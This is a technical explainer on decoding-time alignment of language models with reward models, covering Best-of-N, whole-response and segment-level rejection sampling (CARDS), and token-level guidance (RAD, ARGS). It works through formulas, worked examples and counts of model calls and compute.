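# Decoding-time alignment of language models with reward models: wasted tokens, reward calls and how to reduce them

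## What is decoding-time alignment with a reward model?

Decoding-time alignment is a family of techniques that steer a language model, while it generates text, towards responses that people prefer. These techniques don't change the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training sets). It is also called inference-time or test-time alignment. In its most common form, a base model writes candidate text and a separate reward model scores each candidate by how much people would be likely to prefer it. The decoding software then uses the scores to decide which text to keep.

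"Base" describes the model's role here, and a base model may already have been trained to follow instructions. For example, *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the CARDS method and tested it on two 7-billion-parameter base models that had both had this training.

### Tokens and rewards

Language models generate text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character, and the vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens available to the model. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text, until an end marker or a length limit stops the process. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities at each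 step, as Lambert (2025) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training models after their initial pretraining:

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and the prefix $y_{<t}$ consists of the tokens before token $t$. Because the software draws tokens at random, the same prompt can lead to very different responses, some much better than others.

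A reward model quantifies that difference by computing a single score r(x, y) for a prompt x and a complete response y. It is usually a language model with a small extra output layer, trained on comparisons in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Lambert argues that this works well because people and AI models find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

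To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired choices from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring one response depend only on the gap between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training then looks for the scores that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen response and $y_r$ for the rejected one, it minimises the average of this loss over all the pairs:

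$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

A gap of 0.5 points corresponds to a 62% chance that an annotator prefers the higher-scored response, and a gap of 4.2 points to a 98.5% chance. If the annotator chose the response that scored 4.2 points lower, the loss is about 4.2, compared with 0.015 if they chose the higher-scored one. The pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly therefore have the most influence on training.

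The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change its predictions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. A score of 8.7 means nothing on its own, and the scores of two different reward models are not on a common scale.

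### The target distribution

It might seem natural to look for the response with the highest reward and stop there. But a reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, and it is most reliable on text of the kind that the base model normally writes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give this as one reason for a penalty on moving away from the base model; the other is that the penalty preserves variety in the output. The standard goal is to find the distribution over responses, π, that achieves

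$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)$$

The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_base) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours responses that the base model would rarely write. The problem has an exact solution, the target distribution:

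$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Z(x) is the sum of $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ over all possible responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*})$. The first term does not depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

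The parameter β controls how far π* departs from the base model. If the base model assigns two responses equal probability and one has a reward one point higher, that response is exp(1/β) times as likely as the other under π*. The ratio is about 4.2 at β = 0.7, the value that Li and colleagues used, and about 1.6 at β = 2. π* approaches the base model as β grows, and concentrates on the highest-scoring response as β approaches zero. *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs* (Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis, 2025) instead uses exp(βr), so a large β in its formulas means strong steering.

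Sampling directly from π* is impractical, even with a formula for it, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than 10^576 possible responses of 128 tokens. Sampling one token at a time is also impractical. Under π*, the probability of a next token is proportional to the base model's probability for that token multiplied by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the response. One pass through the base model gives the first factor, but the second depends on the rewards of completions that have not been generated. The practical alternative is to generate text with the base model, score the results and select among them.

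### Best-of-N and whole-response rejection sampling

Best-of-N is the simplest selection rule. The base model generates N complete responses independently, the reward model scores each one, and the software returns the highest-scoring response. According to Lambert, chat products use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers that use extra computation on an answer. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that the rule depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every reward doesn't change its choice. Best-of-N has no β, so N alone controls how strongly it selects, and it doesn't sample from π*. A variant called soft best-of-n comes closer to doing so by choosing among the candidates at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen. Geuter and colleagues use it to approximate the target distribution.

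Whole-response rejection sampling does draw from π*, at least in its exact form. The base model writes one complete response, the reward model scores it, and the software draws a random number ε uniformly between 0 and 1. It keeps the response if

$$\epsilon < \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y) - r_{\max}}{\beta}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. Otherwise it discards the response and the base model starts again. The base model proposes a response y with probability $\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$, and the test passes it with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). Multiplied together, these give the target distribution, and nobody has to compute Z(x).

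*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers write "rejection sampling" when they mean Best-of-N. Lambert's chapter on rejection sampling uses the term for a different method, in which developers generate many responses, keep those with the highest rewards and fine-tune the model on them.

A small example shows how the two selection rules differ. Li and colleagues give several answers to the prompt "Should you lease or buy a car?" along with their rewards. The answers come from different alignment methods, but suppose a single base model could write only four of them, with the invented probabilities in the third column. The remaining columns follow from the formulas with β = 0.7 and $r_{\max}$ = 8.7.

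| Answer | Reward | Base model | Chance of acceptance | Target distribution | Best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: lease if you value flexibility, otherwise buy | 4.5 | 60% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 13.0% |
| B: a list of personal situations and what might suit each | 6.3 | 25% | 3.2% | 7.5% | 39.2% |
| C: depends on how long you will keep the car and on your attitude to risk | 8.2 | 10% | 49.0% | 45.1% | 29.3% |
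| D: lower monthly payments against having to return the car | 8.7 | 5% | 100% | 46.1% | 18.5% |

Suppose the base model writes A, B, A and C. Best-of-4 returns C. Rejection sampling tests each answer as it arrives. With random numbers of 0.41, 0.27, 0.65 and 0.31, it discards the first three answers and keeps C, because 0.31 is below C's acceptance probability of 0.49. If the last number had been 0.80, it would have discarded C and kept sampling, even though C was the best answer so far.

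The average chance of acceptance in the example is 10.9%, so the base model writes about nine complete answers for each one the user sees. In general, the acceptance rate is the average of $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$ over the base model's responses, as given in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (2023). Li and colleagues instead give the expected number of rejections as the maximum of exp(r/β), which leaves out Z(x). For the car question, their expression gives about 250,000 rejections, but the correct number is about eight. Adding a constant to all the rewards would also change their result.

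A larger β raises the acceptance rate but lowers the quality of the output. At β = 2 the acceptance rate in the example rises to 28%, but the weakest answer, A, then makes up 27% of the output. Long responses also tend to lower the acceptance rate. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, the ratio between target and proposal, which limits the acceptance rate, often grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

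In practice $r_{\max}$ is also unknown, so Li and colleagues replace it with a constant and call the variant quasi-rejection sampling. Every response that scores above the constant is accepted, and the further a response scores below it, the less likely it is to be accepted. They describe this as still sampling accurately from the target, which is true only if responses above the constant are rare. Setting the constant to 8.2 in the example raises the acceptance rate to 17%, but the share of the best answer, D, drops from 46% to 29% because the test no longer distinguishes D from C.

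### Comparison with training the weights

Developers usually align a language model by changing its weights. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first fine-tune the model on good examples, then train a reward model on comparisons, and finally adjust the language model to get high rewards without moving too far from its starting point. The last step commonly uses proximal policy optimization (PPO). Li and colleagues note that PPO involves four models: the one in training, a reference copy, the reward model and a model that predicts future reward.

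Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same target distribution and solve it for the reward, which gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{base}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so the intractable Z(x) cancels. Developers can then train the language model $\pi_\theta$ on the comparisons directly:

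$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert judges that DPO performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in the comparisons published so far, though developers of leading models still use it widely because it is simple.

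RLHF, DPO and exact rejection sampling thus aim at the same distribution. RLHF and DPO do the extra computation in advance, during training, after which each response needs only one ordinary generation. Decoding-time methods such as rejection sampling skip this training of the base model and do extra computation on every request.

Decoding-time alignment lets an operator replace the reward model or change β without retraining the base model. It also helps when the base model can't be trained. A team may be able to fine-tune a model of 1 or 7 billion parameters but not one of 70 billion, which is why *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a small guide model. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) adds that a team may not have access to the weights at all.

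Methods differ in how much access to the base model they need. Best-of-N and whole-response rejection sampling only need to draw and score responses, so they work with a model whose interface returns only text. Other methods need the base model's probabilities at each step. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives a general rule for token-level guidance, in which the software adds a weighted reward to each candidate token's log-probability before choosing one. CARDS also uses the base model's probabilities, to decide where to pause for a score. If the base model and reward model divide text into tokens differently, the software has to convert between the two formats.

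Selection is also limited to answers that the base model writes, which *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) identifies as a fundamental limit of sampling methods. In the car example, D makes up 5% of the base model's answers, so it takes 45 drafts to have a 90% chance of seeing D at least once. More drafts also make it more likely that the selected answer scored well because of an error in the reward model.

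The reward model takes up memory alongside the base model, sometimes just as much, because developers often build the two from models of similar size. A smaller reward model can also work. Li and colleagues also steered a 7-billion-parameter model with a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Repeated generation and scoring are the heavier burden. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) calls the delay and memory use from raising N in Best-of-N prohibitive, and both recur with each new prompt.

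## Where do the discarded tokens and the repeated reward calls come from?

The numbers of discarded tokens and reward calls both depend on how much text the base model generates before the reward model scores it. If the software scores only complete responses, it needs few reward calls but discards whole drafts. Scoring candidates for every token discards almost no generated text but takes thousands of reward calls.

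### Counting the calls

A model call is one forward pass through the base model or the reward model. Generating each token takes one base-model call, and scoring each text takes one reward-model call. Li and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens. At that length, Best-of-20 takes 20 × 128 = 2,560 base-model calls and 20 reward calls. It returns one draft and discards the other 19, which contain 2,432 tokens.

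At the other extreme, the software calls the reward model before choosing each token. One base-model call supplies all the candidates for that token, but an ordinary reward model scores only one text at a time. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* that the software therefore has to append each candidate to the prefix and score it with a separate reward call. With 40 candidates per step, a 128-token response takes 128 base-model calls and 40 × 128 = 5,120 reward calls, of which 4,992 score candidates that are discarded. The paper also proposes a reward model that scores every next token at once.

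A method can also fall between the two extremes. Suppose the base model writes 20 candidate pieces of 32 tokens, the software keeps the best one, and this repeats until the response is complete. A 128-token response then takes four rounds and 80 reward calls, but the base model still writes 4 × 20 × 32 = 2,560 tokens. Shorter pieces reduce the number of generated tokens only if each piece also needs fewer candidates.

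### Token-level guidance: RAD and ARGS

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, introduced a token-level method called RAD. They used it to keep text free of toxic language and to make it sound positive or negative. Each step works like this:

1. The base model computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.
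2. The software keeps the k tokens with the highest logits.
3. It appends each of them to the prefix, and the reward model gives each of the k resulting texts a score ρ between 0 and 1.
4. The software adds a multiple of each score to the matching logit, converts the sums into probabilities and draws one token.

With z for the logits and w for the weight on the reward, token v has the probability

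$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(z_v + w\rho_v)}{\sum_{u}\exp(z_u + w\rho_u)}$$

where the sum runs over the k candidates. Adding wρ to a logit multiplies the token's probability by exp(wρ), before the division that makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight does the job of 1/β in the target distribution. Deng and Raffel write it as β, so a large β in their paper means strong steering.

Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the resulting texts score 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. With w = 10, RAD draws them with probabilities of 28%, 38% and 34%. RAD uses the score of an unfinished text in place of the rewards of its possible completions, so its accuracy depends on how well that score predicts those rewards. Deng and Raffel trained their reward model for this purpose by having it predict a whole text's rating from every prefix of that text.

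The RAD experiments used GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, to generate 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. Without steering, 25.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With 20 candidates per step and w = 100, this fell to 0.5%, while perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger language model, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. At w = 300, the toxic rate was 0.1%, but perplexity reached 20, a sign of less fluent text.

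*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) applies the same idea to general human preferences. It uses an ordinary reward model, meant for complete responses. ARGS also adds w times the reward to the base model's score for each candidate. The greedy version picks the token with the highest total, and the stochastic version samples one as RAD does. In the example above, greedy ARGS picks the 60% token with no steering, the 30% token at w = 10 and the 10% token at w = 20.

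On a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, with w = 1.5 and 10 candidates, greedy ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. This measure favours ARGS because the same reward model was used to steer and score the responses. GPT-4, used as a separate judge, rated the ARGS response as better or equally good on 64% of 300 prompts. Stochastic ARGS produced more varied text than greedy ARGS but had a lower average reward, 6.56 against 6.87. Raising w increased the average reward up to a point, then reduced it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours tokens that score well immediately at the expense of the whole response.

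They also found that 40 candidates per step did little better than 10, which matters for the cost. The number of reward calls is proportional to the number of candidates, so the total for a 128-token response depends heavily on this setting:

| Method | Setting used by | Base-model calls | Reward calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-20 | Li and colleagues | 2,560 | 20 | 2,580 |
| Token-level, 10 candidates | Khanov and colleagues | 128 | 1,280 | 1,408 |
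| Token-level, 20 candidates | Deng and Raffel | 128 | 2,560 | 2,688 |
| Token-level, 25 candidates | *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* | 128 | 3,200 | 3,328 |
| Token-level, 40 candidates | Li and colleagues | 128 | 5,120 | 5,248 |

In Li and colleagues' comparison, token-level guidance needs twice as many reward calls as Best-of-20, but it uses four times as many candidates as Khanov and colleagues recommend for a 7-billion-parameter model. With 10 candidates, token-level guidance needs only a little over half as many calls as Best-of-20. Response length matters less for the comparison because both totals grow almost in proportion to it.

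### How many drafts does rejection sampling need?

Best-of-N generates a fixed number of drafts, but whole-response rejection sampling continues until a draft passes the test, so the number of drafts is random. Let A be the average chance that a draft passes, and D the expected number of drafts. The software always generates one draft. With probability 1 − A, it rejects that draft and starts again, which takes D more drafts on average. So D = 1 + (1 − A)D, which gives D = 1/A.

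A is the average of $\exp((r - r_{\max})/\beta)$ over the base model's responses, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. Its reciprocal is the expected number of drafts:

$$D = \frac{\max_y \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\big]}$$

The divisor is Z(x) from the target distribution. Suppose the base model's responses earn a reward of 0 with probability 0.70, a reward of 1 with probability 0.25 and a reward of 2 with probability 0.05. At β = 1 the divisor is 0.70 + 0.25e + 0.05e² = 1.75. The maximum is e² = 7.39, so the software needs 7.39/1.75 = 4.2 drafts on average. Lower values of β make the test stricter:

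| β | Maximum of exp(r/β) | Mean of exp(r/β) | Expected drafts | Base-model calls at 128 tokens per draft | Share of output with reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 1.75 | 4.2 | 541 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 5.28 | 10.3 | 1,324 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 2,981 | 163 | 18.2 | 2,335 | 91% |

As β approaches zero, only responses with a reward of 2 pass. The base model writes one of those in every 20 drafts, so the expected number of drafts rises toward a maximum of 20. The version in Li and colleagues' paper, which leaves out the divisor, would give almost 3,000 rejections at β = 0.25 instead of 17.

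A likely source of the slip is a textbook rule, which *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) states for a case with two outcomes. If M is the largest ratio of target probability to proposal probability, the sampler accepts a fraction 1/M of its proposals. The rule holds when both sets of probabilities add up to one. The weights exp(r/β) become such a ratio only after they are divided by Z(x). *Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2021) includes the missing factor in its formula for the acceptance rate.

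The number of drafts also has a long tail. At β = 0.5 in the example, the average is 10.3 drafts, but 13% of cases need more than 20. Li and colleagues report averages of 19.95 drafts per response on their LLaMA base model and 15.38 on Mistral 7B. The LLaMA average is so close to 20 that the software may have stopped after 20 drafts. On Mistral, each draft took 109 base-model calls on average, because some responses ended before the 128-token limit. The 2,560 calls listed for Best-of-20 on the same model are calculated as if every draft reached that limit, so the figure is probably too high.

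Because the highest possible reward is unknown in practice, *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* estimates the acceptance probabilities from 64 sampled responses. The method produces training data, so the 64 responses are generated once per training prompt, but a chatbot using it would have to generate 64 responses for every request.

Quasi-rejection sampling uses a chosen constant instead. Eikema and colleagues, who introduced it, proved that the resulting error is at most the share of the target distribution that lies above the constant. The error is measured as total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses. In the example at β = 0.5, setting the constant at a reward of 1 cuts the expected drafts from 10.3 to 2.5, but the share of responses with a reward of 2 falls from 52% to 13%. The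 error is 39 percentage points, within the limit of 52.

The right constant also depends on the reward model's scale. Li and colleagues aimed for a reward of 8.5 with the LLaMA model and 9.0 with Mistral. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* uses 12.0 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model from 2025 or later.

### Why calls differ in cost

Li and colleagues add base-model calls and reward calls together, reasoning that one pass through either model takes about the same compute. But the compute also depends on how many tokens the pass processes. Deng and Raffel estimate that a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token.

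When a base model generates text, it processes only one new token per call, because the software caches the intermediate results for earlier tokens. A reward model that scores a finished response has to process every token in it. In Best-of-20 with 128-token responses, the 20 reward calls cover 20 × 128 = 2,560 tokens, as many as the base model writes. If the two models are the same size, the reward model does half of the arithmetic with less than 1% of the calls. Prompts add to its share unless the software caches them too.

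For token-level guidance, caching in the reward model makes a far bigger difference. If the reward model reads the whole response so far for each of 40 candidates at each of 128 steps, it processes 40 × (1 + 2 + … + 128) = 330,240 tokens. RAD avoids this with a one-directional reward model, in which each token's representation depends only on the tokens before it. The model can therefore reuse the earlier representations and process only the 40 new tokens at each step, which reduces the total to 5,120. In a bidirectional model, each representation also depends on later tokens, so the model would have to recompute all of them whenever a token is added.

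Khanov and colleagues describe the same kind of reuse for ARGS, but they give a total cost that grows with the square of the response length, while Deng and Raffel's grows in proportion to it. The totals differ because Deng and Raffel count the tokens that the reward model processes, while Khanov and colleagues count the comparisons between each new token and all the earlier ones. For a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and 128 tokens of context, those comparisons are about 0.3% of the arithmetic by Deng and Raffel's formula, so counting tokens is accurate enough here.

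With caching, and with a language model and reward model of equal size, token-level guidance with 40 candidates processes 5,248 tokens and Best-of-20 processes 5,120. The two methods therefore do nearly the same amount of arithmetic, even though token-level guidance makes twice as many calls. The running times Li and colleagues measured for them differ by less than 4%.

But the cache takes up memory. Deng and Raffel note that storing and copying it for every candidate reduces how much text a GPU can generate per second. A reward model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B needs about half a megabyte of cache per token at 16-bit precision, so forty separate copies of a 128-token prefix would take up about 2.7 gigabytes.

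Model size can matter even more than caching. The reward model in RAD is GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters. Deng and Raffel calculate that, with 20 candidates per step, using it multiplies the computation needed for generation by 3.4 on GPT-2 Large, but only by 1.03 on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their figures imply a factor of 1.26 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The number of reward calls per token is the same for all three.

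Toxicity and sentiment are narrow properties, though, and a model this small may not be able to judge whether a long answer is helpful. Recent work on general preferences uses much larger reward models. With 25 candidates per step, adding an 8-billion-parameter reward model to a base model of the same size would bring the total computation to 26 times that of the base model alone, even with caching. Deng and Raffel also found that RAD reduced toxicity less on LLaMA than on GPT-2 Large. They suggest this may be because LLaMA and the reward model divide text into tokens differently, and they recommend a small reward model from the same family as the base model.

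### Total computation and waiting time

The number of calls is also a poor measure of how long a user waits, because a GPU can run many of them in parallel. Best-of-20 can write all 20 drafts at once. The base model runs 128 times on a batch of 20 texts, and the reward model then scores the finished drafts together, for a total of 129 rounds. Token-level guidance can score its 40 candidates together, but the base model can't start on the next token until the software has picked the current one. The two models therefore have to alternate, which takes 256 rounds.

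Rejection sampling is slow if it generates drafts one after another. In the example with β = 0.5, it takes an average of 10.3 drafts of 129 rounds each, or about 1,330 rounds. It is faster to generate a batch of 20 drafts at once and return the first that passes the test. This still samples from the target distribution, and 87% of batches contain at least one acceptable draft. But batching discards more tokens, because it generates 20 drafts in many cases where one or two would have been enough.

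When a GPU handles a single request, running a small batch often takes little longer than running one text, because much of the time goes on reading the model's weights from memory, which the GPU does once per pass in either case. For the same reason, scoring a whole response can take about as long as writing one token, despite requiring 128 times the arithmetic. Khanov and colleagues found that ARGS, with 10 candidates per step and a base model of 2.7 billion parameters, took only 1.9 times as long as ordinary greedy decoding, although it made 11 model calls for each token. Its reward model was also much smaller than the base model, with at most 350 million parameters.

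A busy server has less spare capacity because it already fills its batches with requests from different users. Generating twenty drafts for one user then takes up space that could have served 19 others, and the extra computation raises costs or lengthens queues.

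## How does segment-level rejection sampling work?

Segment-level rejection sampling accepts or rejects short runs of tokens instead of complete responses. The base model generates one segment, and the reward model scores the response so far. The algorithm then either keeps the segment or discards it and has the base model generate another from the same point. A rejection therefore wastes only that segment.

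### Why segments help

Suppose a response has seven segments, all of which must be good, and each has an independent 1/2 chance of being good. A complete draft succeeds with probability (1/2)^7, or 1 in 128. Whole-response rejection sampling needs 128 drafts on average, which contain 896 segments. If the software tests each segment as it arrives, it needs an average of two attempts per position, or 14 segments in total.

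Seven segments is a realistic number. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured average segment length of 18.4 tokens for CARDS, so a seven-segment response has about 128 tokens. At that length, the base model generates about 16,500 tokens with whole-response sampling and 260 with segment-level sampling.

The difference grows quickly with response length. If each of K segments passes with probability p, whole-response sampling generates K/p^K segments on average, and segment-level sampling generates K/p. With p = 1/2, doubling the response from 7 to 14 segments raises the average from 896 to about 229,000 for whole-response sampling, and from 14 to 28 for segment-level sampling. The same reasoning applies to graded rewards if the total reward is a sum of independent contributions from the segments. In that case exp(r/β) is a product with one factor per segment, so the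 acceptance rate for complete drafts is the product of the segments' acceptance rates.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that does not assume independence. In whole-response rejection sampling, the expected number of drafts equals the largest ratio of the target distribution's probability for a response to the base model's. Even if the ratio for each step, given the text before it, is at most 2, the ratio for a response of H steps can reach 2^H. Sampling step by step takes work that grows only with H times the largest single-step ratio, provided that the sampler has accurate scores for unfinished text.

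In real responses, segments depend on each other, which can shrink the saving. At one extreme, the first segment alone determines whether the whole response is good. Half of all complete drafts then succeed, so whole-response sampling generates 14 segments on average and segment-level sampling generates 8. Requests for harmful information may come close to this case, because the first sentence often determines whether the model refuses.

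A strong ending can also make up for a weak opening. Whole-response sampling would keep such a draft, but segment-level sampling may discard its opening before the base model generates the ending.

In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, CARDS used 833 base-model calls per response, about a third of the 2,554 used by whole-response sampling. In the idealised case, the saving is 64-fold. CARDS generated at least 6.5 tokens for every token it kept, compared with two in the idealised case.

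### The CARDS algorithm

Li and colleagues, at Purdue University, released the first version of CARDS in June 2024. It works as follows:

1. The reward model scores the prompt on its own, and the software uses this score to set a starting threshold.
2. The base model writes a candidate segment from the current prefix, drawing each token from the 40 most probable ones. The segment ends when the model becomes uncertain about the next token, or at a length limit such as 32 tokens.
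3. The software appends the candidate to the prefix, and the reward model scores the prompt and the whole extended prefix together.
4. The software compares this score with the threshold for the current length and calculates the candidate's chance of passing.
5. It draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is below the chance of passing, the extended prefix becomes the new prefix. Otherwise, the software discards the candidate and returns to step 2 with the old prefix.
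6. The process continues until the base model writes an end marker or the response reaches 128 tokens.

With y′ for the extended prefix and t for its length in tokens, the chance of passing is

$$P(\text{accept}) = \min\left(1,\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y') - \tau(t)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

where τ(t) is the threshold. This is quasi-rejection sampling applied to a prefix instead of a complete response. At β = 0.7, the chance of passing halves with every 0.49 points below the threshold.

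To see why this test might still approximate the target distribution, take the exact probability that the target distribution gives to a segment s after the prefix $y_{<t}$:

$$\pi^{*}(s \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{base}}(s \mid x, y_{<t})\; \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta) \mid x, y_{<t}, s\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(r/\beta) \mid x, y_{<t}\big]}$$

As with single tokens, both averages are taken over the possible completions. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so only the numerator affects the choice between them. Li and colleagues replace the numerator with exp(r(x, y′)/β), which uses the reward of the unfinished response. If this approximation is accurate, the test gives each segment the right weight.

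The derivation also shows why the reward model scores the whole prefix. A segment that reads well on its own can contradict or repeat an earlier sentence, and only a score for the combined text can reflect that.

### A rising threshold

A fixed threshold would be hard to set, because longer prefixes tend to get higher scores from the reward model. A threshold that suits a finished response would block nearly every opening segment. Li and colleagues therefore raise it in a straight line as the response grows:

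$$\tau(t) = r_0 + t\,\frac{r^{*} - r_0}{n}, \qquad r_0 = (1-\alpha)\,r(x) + \alpha\,r^{*}$$

Here r* is the target reward for the finished response, n is the maximum length and r(x) is the score of the prompt alone. The parameter α sets where the threshold starts. At α = 0 it starts at r(x), and at α = 1 it equals r* throughout. Li and colleagues used α = 0.5, β = 0.7 and n = 128, with r* = 8.5 for the LLaMA model.

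Suppose the prompt scores 4.5. The threshold then starts at 6.5, halfway between 4.5 and 8.5, and rises by one point every 64 tokens. At token 64 it is 7.5. A candidate that brings the prefix to a score of 7.0 at that point has a 49% chance of passing, and one that brings it to 6.0 has a 12% chance. The table follows the first half of a response with invented scores and random numbers:

| Candidate | Ends at token | Score of prefix | Threshold | Chance of passing | Random number | Result |
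|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5.9 | 6.75 | 30% | 0.52 | discard |
| 2 | 20 | 6.6 | 6.81 | 74% | 0.40 | keep |
| 3 | 44 | 7.4 | 7.19 | 100% | 0.87 | keep |
| 4 | 64 | 6.0 | 7.50 | 12% | 0.33 | discard |
| 5 | 64 | 7.0 | 7.50 | 49% | 0.21 | keep |

After the fourth candidate fails, the base model resumes from token 44, whereas whole-response sampling would have gone back to the beginning. After five candidates, the base model has written 100 tokens, of which 64 remain, and the reward model has scored the prompt and all five candidates.

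The threshold depends on where a candidate ends, so two candidates from the same prefix can have different thresholds. In this example, a candidate that is 24 tokens longer than another has a threshold 0.375 points higher. If both have the same score and it is below both thresholds, the longer one passes 59% as often. The higher threshold offsets some of the advantage longer text has in reward scores. However, the threshold's slope comes from the choice of r*, α and n, so it is not guaranteed to cancel that advantage exactly.

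Li and colleagues start the threshold above the prompt's score because they consider the first few segments more important to the final result. Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) provide some indirect support in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They divided responses into blocks of equal length and kept the highest-scoring candidate for each block. With the same total number of candidates, generating more of them for the early blocks worked better than spreading them evenly, and generating more for the late blocks worked worst. This order held on all four datasets, which covered harmful requests, film reviews and school mathematics. They varied the number of candidates rather than a threshold, so the result supports a strict start but doesn't show that α = 0.5 is the right setting.

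### How strict should the test be?

As β approaches zero, the test becomes a hard threshold that rejects every candidate below τ. On the LLaMA model, Li and colleagues found that a hard threshold gave an average reward of 9.01 and took 1,137 model calls per response, counting both models. The probabilistic test gave 8.71 and took 779 calls. The hard threshold took 46% more calls for 0.30 points of reward, and Li and colleagues recommend the probabilistic version.

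The difference in reward between the probabilistic and hard versions is less certain than the difference in calls. In the main experiment, the probabilistic version with the same listed settings got an average reward of 8.30 with 873 calls. Its two runs therefore differ by 0.41 points, more than the gap between the two versions. They also differ by 94 calls, but this is well below the extra 359 calls that the hard threshold needed.

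Li and colleagues also tried 15 values of β with three values of r*. Each cell below gives the average reward, followed by the total number of model calls per response:

| β | r* = 8.0 | r* = 8.5 | r* = 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.26 / 1,712 | 7.85 / 1,872 | 7.20 / 2,247 |
| 0.4 | 8.56 / 890 | 8.32 / 1,072 | 8.98 / 1,161 |
| 0.7 | 8.08 / 640 | 8.71 / 779 | 8.48 / 960 |
| 1.0 | 7.31 / 670 | 7.86 / 758 | 7.74 / 922 |
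| 1.4 | 5.52 / 981 | 5.60 / 1,172 | 5.73 / 1,316 |
| 2.0 | 3.57 / 1,074 | 3.50 / 1,195 | 3.50 / 1,375 |

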